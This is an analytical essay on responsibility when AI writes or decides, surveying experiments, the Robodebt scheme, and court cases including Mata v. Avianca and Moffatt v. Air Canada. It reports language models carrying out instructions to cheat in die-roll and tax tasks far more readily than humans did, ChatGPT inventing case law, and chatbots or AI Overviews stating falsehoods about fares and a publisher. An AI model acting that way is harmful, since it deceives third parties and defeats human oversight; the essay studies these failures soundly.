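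Language models followed instructions to cheat far more often than human agents did. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, human agents complied about 40 per cent of the time, even though they earned a bonus for doing what the instruction's writer wanted. The language models complied about 95 per cent of the time. In the tax version, the rates were about 25 per cent for humans and 60 per cent for the models.

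The tax results also show how people resisted. When asked to declare no income, 35 per cent of both the human agents and the machines declared all of it. Another 39 per cent of the human agents declared part of it, compared with only 4 per cent of the machines. A clerk given the order to deny every claim with an unexplained deposit might likewise deny the most doubtful ones and quietly set the rest aside. Replacing her with software removes that partial resistance, even if the manager who gives the order is no less honest than before.

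Warnings to the models generally reduced cheating, but seldom by enough. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still complied with requests to cheat more often than not after a reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity", and even after their background instructions explicitly banned misreporting die rolls. Only the same ban at the end of the user's message changed their usual response, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it there. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current systems would comply, though the human rates should stay relevant for longer.

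People can also delegate by choosing an agent whose record suits them. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Choosing by record may be closer to how an organisation buys software than setting the dial is. An office that wants to spend less on benefits could choose the system that denied the most claims in a trial, without asking for a wrongful denial.

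However, the stakes in these experiments were a few cents, far less than someone's rent. Cheating in the die-roll task cost only the researchers money, and although the tax version took money from a charity, no participant met anyone who lost by it. An official who sets a denial policy gains no cash from it, works among colleagues who may object and knows that an auditor could read her instructions. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or tempt them more. The experiments did not vary whether participants would later have to explain their instructions to anyone, though we would learn the most about accountability from that comparison.

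The experiments also leave open whether people felt less responsible when they delegated. Köbis and colleagues asked about guilt and responsibility, but the answers formed no clear pattern. The experiments do show that some ways of delegating produce more dishonest requests. In both the die-roll and the tax versions, 74 per cent of those who had written instructions said they would do such a task themselves in future rather than delegate it.

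### Blame for a conversation that fails

AI can also affect how much responsibility the recipient of a message assigns to its sender. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, tested this with an app that suggests replies. "Moral crumple zone" is Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, as the plant operators did after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Hohenstein and Jung found the opposite effect, with blame shifting from a person to the AI.

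Researchers recruited 113 students and analysed the conversations of 98. Each student messaged a stranger and had ten minutes to agree with them on a ranking of nine people, the top five of whom would get places in a lifeboat. The stranger worked for the researchers and followed a script that either led to agreement or prevented it. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which offered them ready-made replies to tap. The stranger never sent any of these replies.

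Afterwards the students divided responsibility for the outcome by percentage. When the conversation had failed, WhatsApp users assigned an average of 83.5 per cent to their partner, and Allo users assigned 64 per cent. Both groups took a similar share themselves, at 16.5 and 20 per cent respectively. Allo users assigned the remaining 16 per cent or so to the AI, but that average drops to 7.5 per cent without the few most extreme answers. When the conversation had gone well, the AI received almost no credit.

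The comparison is weakened by the answer options, because only Allo users could choose the AI. WhatsApp users had to split all the blame between two people, and they might have moved some of it to "the time limit" if the form had offered that as a third option. Participants in both groups also couldn't blame Google, which built the app, so the experiment cannot show how people would divide blame between an AI system and the company behind it. In addition, only 24 students in each group had a conversation that failed.

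The students' ratings of trust are harder to dismiss, because both groups answered the same questions about their partner. Allo users trusted their partner more, whether or not the conversation had succeeded. The apps differed in other ways, and Allo users also wrote less, so the suggested replies may not fully explain the difference. But if Hohenstein and Jung are right, the AI gave the students a reason to forgive their partner rather than to excuse themselves.

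### Signing text that a machine wrote

People will put their names to text they do not regard as their own, as Draxler, Werner and colleagues found in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023). In their first experiment, 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves. For the others they used GPT-3, an early language model, and either edited its draft, chose among three drafts or accepted the only draft offered. They tended to say that the machine-written cards should belong to the AI. But when they uploaded the cards to a website and filled in a blank author field, no more than seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any card.

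A second experiment suggests that the blank field contributed a lot to this. Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people one postcard supposedly written by an AI and another supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and offered them a menu of possible authors. This time 71 people credited the AI and 79 credited a human ghostwriter. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the menu may not explain the whole change. Still, listing the AI as an option on a form seems an easy way to get more people to admit using it.

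People who sign an AI-written postcard may be accepting responsibility for its words, as a senator does when standing by a ghostwritten speech. Some participants reasoned this way, calling the AI a tool and saying its use was fine if the sender reviewed the text first. However, Draxler and colleagues asked who should own the text, not whether the signer would defend it if someone objected. The postcards also described trips that never happened, so they contained little that anyone would object to.

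The stakes are higher when students write to their teachers. In *Delegating Before Learning*, Ren and Cho (2026) interviewed twelve students at North American universities, who listed the kinds of people they had written to over six months and the channels they had used. The students reported using AI for 62 of the 80 combinations of recipient and channel that involved teaching or administrative staff, but for only 6 of the 30 that involved other students. They used it especially for delicate messages, such as asking for an extension or explaining a missed deadline.

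The students checked whether the AI's text looked AI-written and whether it sounded like them. Neither check would show whether the explanation for the missed deadline was true, or whether the student could back it up if the instructor asked. Perhaps the students took that for granted, since most people would notice an invented illness in an email about themselves. But some sent the text unchanged, and none reworked a whole message. Ren and Cho had analysed only six of the interviews in depth, so the study can't show how common this habit is.

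These students cared a great deal about how the instructor would see them. They used AI most with the people who could judge them, and they said they did so because they doubted their own writing. Their use of AI therefore does not show that they were indifferent to being answerable. They seem to have handed over the work of deciding what to say, which is also the work that prepares someone to answer questions about it.

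### How recipients react to disclosure

People have good reason to hide their use of AI. In all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran, with more than 5,000 participants in total, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 per cent when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent. Saying that a human had reviewed the output did not prevent the drop, and trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI.

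People therefore have an incentive to conceal their use of AI, because disclosing it puts them at a definite disadvantage and concealing it does so only if someone finds out. A rule that required disclosure without checking compliance would mostly penalise the people who obeyed it.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, by Schilke and Reimann, reports a follow-up experiment in which 94 people were asked to imagine working in a warehouse and shown a notice dismissing a co-worker. Half of them saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the rest. They also rated his working practices as less typical, and rated him as less committed to his job and less authentic.

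Participants trusted the director less even though he sent the notice in his own name and the co-worker would know exactly whom to confront. They apparently thought he should have taken the trouble to write it himself. This result complicates the idea that people object to AI-written text because it leaves them no one to hold responsible.

Some people raise accountability themselves. Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and 76 had concerns. One wrote that moral legitimacy requires "clarity about accountability". The researchers had just asked about moral legitimacy, though, so the remark does not show how often people would think of accountability unprompted.

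In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail news articles gave about the use of AI, and found that only some disclosures reduced trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, so readers may want to know how a newspaper uses AI even when knowing makes them think less of an article.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, by Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, reports two studies with 399 participants and finds that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If so, a kind message should earn the sender less credit and a rude one less blame. This may explain why disclosing AI use can reduce trust in a sender, while suggested replies can reduce the blame placed on a conversation partner. Hohenstein and Jung's uncooperative stranger would benefit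 from this effect, but someone who sends a thoughtful letter of condolence would get less credit for it.

### Whether a label stops people from hearing a speaker

Sympathetic messages allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the words the same and change only the stated author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies of this kind, with 6,282 participants. The researchers told participants that AI-written replies came from either a person or an AI. People rated the same reply as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written it.

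The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, since an analysis of someone's problem may be useful whoever wrote it, but an expression of sympathy means little if nobody feels it. Some participants suspected, unprompted, that a supposedly human reply had involved AI, and they found it less empathic and supportive. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

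Rubin and colleagues' results show that people take the source of a message into account, and that they discount sympathy from a machine most when it matters most that a person is behind it. Roy holds that disclosure does not stop people from treating a machine as a speaker. The results refute this claim if it means that a label makes no difference.

A weaker reading of Roy could still be right. Someone can find a machine's sympathy less valuable and still react to it as sympathy, much as a person can be moved by an actor. Rubin and colleagues measured how much people valued the replies, not whether anyone expected the AI to stand by them. Hohenstein and Jung's results give the weaker reading a little support, because some students who knew that the suggestions came from software still assigned it part of the blame. But the form had a box for the AI, which may have prompted them to do so.

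Most of the disclosure experiments do not test the claim, because they concern a person who used AI, such as the professor or the designer, and who is still there to answer for it. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving participants a false statement from a clearly labelled chatbot and letting them find out that it was false. They could then ask participants whether they felt that someone had lied to them and who owed them an explanation. Participants who named the chatbot would support Roy, while those who named the company would be treating the chatbot as the company's proxy.

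### Individual reactions and social norms

Roy makes the larger claim that empty promises from machines will gradually weaken what people expect of one another. None of these experiments can establish that, because none follows people for more than a few days. They show how individuals react to a label or a form, but a norm changes over years, as many people alter what they expect and tolerate.

Total dishonesty could rise even if everyone involved still believed that cheating is wrong. Köbis and colleagues point out that machines make delegation easy and frequent, so people might make more dishonest requests overall even if the share of dishonest requests stayed the same. If a higher share of agents also obeyed, more of those requests would be carried out.

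Predictions about the norm differ. Anat Perry, who worked with Rubin, warns in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere as people come to assume that AI wrote them all. Schilke and Reimann expect that the penalty for disclosure may shrink as AI becomes routine, but say in a University of Arizona article that it is unclear whether it will. Ren and Cho hypothesise that students who delegate heavily will still recognise a good professional email but become less able to write one. They say that testing this would require following students over time, which they have not done.

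People trust a manager less for using ChatGPT to write his letters, which is some evidence that they still expect him to write them himself. If they no longer cared, they would have no reason to trust him less. So if this loss of trust disappeared, it might look as though the expectation had disappeared too.

But the trust penalty could shrink for two different reasons. People might come to regard AI as they regard a word processor, and assume that whoever signs a letter has read it and will answer for it. Or they might stop expecting anyone to have read it. Trust ratings could be the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment over several years, include a letter that turns out to be false, and ask recipients what they think the signer owes them.

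## Whether a human reviewer or signatory restores responsibility

If recipients no longer know whether anyone read a letter before it went out, an organisation can require someone to read and sign it. Governments, hospitals, courts and journals all rely on this remedy. It would give the benefits claimant a name to ask for, and the signer would have something to lose. But whether the signer can answer for the denial depends on what he could do before signing.

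### What approval requires

Suppose the benefits office hires a reviewer who must approve every denial letter. He receives 300 letters in an eight-hour day, so he has 96 seconds for each if he never takes a break. A proper check takes fifteen minutes, so he could do only 32 in a day. In this office, 2,000 of every 30,000 denials are wrong, which means about 20 of his 300 letters are wrong. If he checked 32 letters at random and approved the rest unread, he would find about two of those 20. If he spent 96 seconds on every letter, he might notice a sum that does not add up, but he would not discover that a deposit was the repayment of a loan.

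More time would not help the reviewer if he saw only the letter. He needs the claimant's file, including anything the system could not take into account, and he has to know the income rules well enough to see that a repaid loan is not income. He also needs the authority to refuse. If every reversal requires his manager's consent or makes him miss his daily target, he will soon learn to approve whatever the system decides.

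The reviewer also needs his own reasons, because "the system flagged it" would not justify the denial to the claimant. He does not have to work out the case from scratch. A senior doctor who countersigns a junior's diagnosis has her own reasons if she has looked at the scan and would have objected if it had shown something else. A fair test of any approval is whether the reviewer would have withheld it if the decision had been wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a similar condition, called tracking, that the system's behaviour must respond to the human's reasons.

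The office could save the reviewer's time by sending him only the doubtful cases. But if the system treats the March deposit as certain income, he will never see the claimant's letter. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not just on how competent they are.

Even a reviewer with an hour for each file might not learn about the loan from the bank records, because only the claimant and her brother know about it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the official who uses the system, and should also cover whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision. In this case, a five-minute call to the claimant would probably achieve more than an hour spent on the file.

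### Automation bias

Even people who have the time and knowledge to check a machine tend to rely on it too much and to discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

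These radiologists had the scan in front of them and knew how to read it, so they had most of what the benefits reviewer lacks. The drop may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the higher figures include any help from correct ones. The product was also imaginary, and a hospital would presumably not keep a tool that was wrong so often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In the benefits office, approving a denial takes one click, while reversing it takes a telephone call and a new calculation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, says that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations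 from the system do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in bad advice.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers do not always defer to AI. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, although in its authors' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show what they would have done with a wrong one.

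Better design can also reduce the bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six invented cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light rating its advice on each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings behind the traffic light, so the doctors' extra caution depended partly on other AI systems.

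### Rules that require a human

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks this kind of evidence undermines policies that rely on human oversight. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it seem safe to adopt a flawed or contentious algorithm. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error.

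A poor reviewer may be better than none. The reviewer in the benefits office finds two wrong denials a day, so two families keep their rent money. But if the city council accepted the system only because a human would check every letter, then the 18 wrong denials he misses result partly from the promise of a reviewer. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before putting both to public review.

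European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues have since tested oversight on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions for a living. The participants made such decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a biased one. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system it came from, so they often overruled the AI but were no more likely to do so when it was discriminatory. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the project, adds that professionals often put their company's interests before fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

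This result is awkward for any office that measures oversight by how often its reviewers disagree with the machine. Reviewers can also reduce the benefit of a good system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

The most familiar legal rule on human review is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

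The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation could claim to fall outside it by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An inspector would still have to find out what the reviewer does in his 96 seconds.

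The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way of avoiding the article in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decision itself, because the bank decided whether to lend.

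The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It worried that treating only the bank as making a decision would leave a gap in protection. The woman could then question only the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her no explanation under Article 22. The judgment therefore puts the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, cites the case as linking fairness to human intervention, but the judgment does at least as much to stop a nominal human decision from hiding an automated one.

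On this reasoning, if the benefits reviewer approves nearly every denial that the system recommends, the recommendation may itself be the decision. National courts still have to judge how strongly a reviewer must rely on the system for this to apply, which may be difficult where reviewers overrule it in, say, one case in ten.

### The moral crumple zone

A nominal reviewer may also become a moral crumple zone, taking blame that belongs elsewhere. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system protects the technology by taking the blame when it fails.

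One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots and removed the protections that normally prevent a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

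The French investigators blamed the equipment, the training and the crew's responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up on this model and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish traces the lopsided blame partly to the rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, so the failure can only be the pilot's. Yet long hours of monitoring erode the skills a pilot needs in an emergency.

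The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and Elish does not deny that operators' errors contribute to accidents. She acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. But she objects that responsibility stayed with the pilots while control moved elsewhere. Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

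The benefits reviewer is exposed to blame because his name is on the letter and he could, in principle, have caught the error. If a wrongly denied claimant loses her flat, a journalist can identify the reviewer within an hour, but would need much longer to find out who set the reviewer's quota of 300 letters.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes people from a process, and how little some kinds of review would have helped. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that the scheme was not technically an AI system. It applied a fixed rule, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

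Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains how robodebt calculated debts. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The department divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the figures did not match, the system automatically raised a debt. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported none. The government therefore appears to have overpaid her.

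The method breached the Social Security Act, yet 526,000 people received debt notices. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Some people borrowed money or drew down their pensions to repay debts they did not owe. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving notices gave evidence to the later inquiry.

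Compliance officers traditionally checked discrepancies and contacted the people involved. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that in robodebt's online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them. Allens Hub, a technology law centre in Sydney, said in a 2023 submission that recipients had no effective access to human arbiters because there was no functional appeals process.

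Some people reached a human who could judge their case. Community Legal Centres Australia says that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many decisions, but the scheme continued. These tribunal members had the time, information and competence to review a debt and the authority to cancel it, but they could not make the department stop using averaging for everyone else.

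A lawyer quoted in IDM summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but whether that would have helped depends on the human's job. A reviewer who checked whether the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved nearly every notice. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, lists a manual process among the scheme's phases, so the scheme evidently ran with some human involvement. It needed someone who could say that the rule was unlawful and had the authority to stop its use.

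According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. A class action followed, then a Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023 and made 56 recommendations. Some set specific duties, such as requiring staff to contact a recipient before removing a marker of vulnerability from their file. It is much easier to check whether someone made that contact than whether there was a human in the loop. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission also wanted the government to tell people when a decision about them was automated and how to challenge it.

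Findings against individual officials came later still. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the department, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that legal advice was sought and creating a culture that prevented people from raising problems properly.

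The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as minister and later became prime minister. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that Morrison blamed department officials and welcomed the finding that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice.

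Withnell and Wilson had to account for what they had done, but the commission did not refer them for prosecution, because their key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. The corruption findings concerned what the two had told other officials, so a recipient could not learn from those findings why she had received her notice. Most of the people who answered for Robodebt did so years after recipients had needed someone to ask.

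AI's role in a much deadlier error is still disputed. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that the American military's Maven system, supplied by Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, although many people may have been reviewing targets at once. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. We cannot tell how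 much review the final decision involved without knowing how long anyone spent on the school or what they could see.

### Signing for words a machine wrote

A signature is a fairer basis for blame when the signer could easily have checked what he signed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief, without looking up the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find them, the two men submitted what appeared to be the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

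The High Court in London took a similar view in June 2025 in *Ayinde v. Haringey*, in which the barrister for a homeless man seeking housing had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to find them, but the court did not accept her explanation and referred her to her regulator. In a second case the court considered with it, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges also called on the heads of chambers and law firms to take practical measures, so they did not treat the signatories as solely at fault.

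These lawyers had nearly everything that the benefits reviewer lacks. They could look up a case in a few minutes, they knew how to read it, and nobody could make them file a brief they had not checked. The rule they broke is much older than language models. A lawyer who signed a brief full of citations a trainee had invented would have been just as much at fault, because the signature lets a judge rely on the brief without asking who wrote it. The penalties have not deterred everyone, and courts keep finding invented citations.

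Journals require human authors for a related reason. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has four criteria for authorship. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues write that a language model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the design or analysis of a study and by drafting the manuscript. An author must also approve the final version. A model can produce words of approval, but they do not make it accountable as a researcher's approval does. The last criterion is accountability for all aspects of the work, including questions about its accuracy or integrity. Models cannot meet this criterion, so *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list them as authors.

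In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) defend this refusal on philosophical grounds. They imagine a teacher who gives a student, Alice, top marks for a paper that ChatGPT wrote. If Alice had written it, the teacher could ask her what she meant by a passage and expect her to clarify, justify or regret it. Expecting any of this from ChatGPT makes little sense. They accept that it sounds natural to say "You didn't author that essay, ChatGPT did", but they think an author has to know what she is writing about and own the content.

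They also accept that a person can be the author of words she did not write down, for example by dictating them or giving a secretary the gist. This makes it hard to say when a ChatGPT user stops being an author. A researcher who supplies the argument and corrects every paragraph resembles someone dictating a letter, while Alice, whose own writing played no role, does not. Journals can avoid settling the question by requiring whoever signs the paper to be able to defend it, however it was written.

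A signature may still not be enough to restore responsibility. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing 2026) gives the example of a historical report whose citations are all genuine, but whose main causal claim repeats another scholar's without considering the contrary evidence. Such a report can pass every check and others can come to cite it, although nobody can give reasons for its central judgement, answer objections to it or withdraw it. Checking the citations would have saved the lawyers in *Mata*, but it would not enable a signatory to defend this report.

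Porsdam Mann and colleagues also argue that people who use language models are still to blame for bad results but deserve less credit for good ones. Carelessness is enough for blame, so a person who publishes a false statement that ChatGPT wrote can be at fault even if he put no effort into it. Credit usually requires effort, talent or sacrifice, and typing a short request may involve none of these. They call the result an "achievement gap", in which people do useful work but can claim little of it as their own achievement. They followed their own advice on disclosure by attaching the brainstorming document they had produced with ChatGPT.

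The asymmetry also exists outside AI. Readers blame a proofreader for the misprints that remain and never learn about the ones she caught. But the asymmetry is less complete than it may seem, because checking can take considerable skill. A reviewer who notices that a deposit from a claimant's brother looks like the repayment of a loan has done something the system could not do, and deserves credit for it.

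A reviewer may get no credit for catching a wrong denial. If he rings the claimant and reverses the decision, the office's records may show only that he processed fewer letters that day. But if he approves the denial and she loses her flat, his name is on the letter. An employer who wants careful reviewers would have to count the wrong denials they catch and give them time to look, which would use up some of the system's savings.

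## How courts attribute false statements made by AI

No person signs the answers a company's chatbot gives customers, and usually no one reads them before they are sent. When a false answer loses someone money or harms their reputation, a court may have to decide whose statement it was. Judges have mostly decided this by looking at who runs the service, how an ordinary reader would take the words, and what the relevant branch of law requires, without asking whether a machine can assert anything. Differences between branches of law explain much of the disagreement between courts.

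### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page on the same website, where the policy excluded customers who had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the refund within a week. An employee later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

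In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is his reading of the defence, although later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Taken literally, the airline's argument was broader, because it would also have excused the airline for what a human employee said at the check-in desk.

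Rivers held, in only a few sentences, that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The philosophers' idea of proxy speech leads to the same result, but Rivers did not claim that the airline spoke through the chatbot.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information it gave him was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in giving it, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Rivers found all five and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other.

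The test still required carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so it had little evidence that it had taken care. A company with good records of testing its chatbot might do better. The airline also mentioned terms in its tariff but did not submit them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a contract can exclude liability for a chatbot's mistakes.

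Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and 812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares he lists add up to ten dollars more than the total he used, so the award was probably ten dollars too low.)

The decision has had more influence than its rank would suggest, probably because its reasoning does not depend on the technology. The case may not even involve a language model, since Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange that month between Paul Daly and other private-law scholars, Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

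### The Munich ruling against Google

Moffatt was a customer who relied on what a company said about its own fares. But a person whom an AI system falsely accuses of fraud may have no dealings with the company. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided such a case on 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26).

The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam. In January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. It began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to other companies with a reputation for subscription traps, which lure customers into paid subscriptions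 without their knowledge. Six days later, a second overview added the accusation that the publisher billed people for services such as business listings based on phone calls that never took place.

The publishers had nothing to do with those companies, and submitted a sworn statement from the German publishers' and booksellers' association confirming this. The first source cited in both overviews was a law firm's warning about someone else. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. They then used Google's online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

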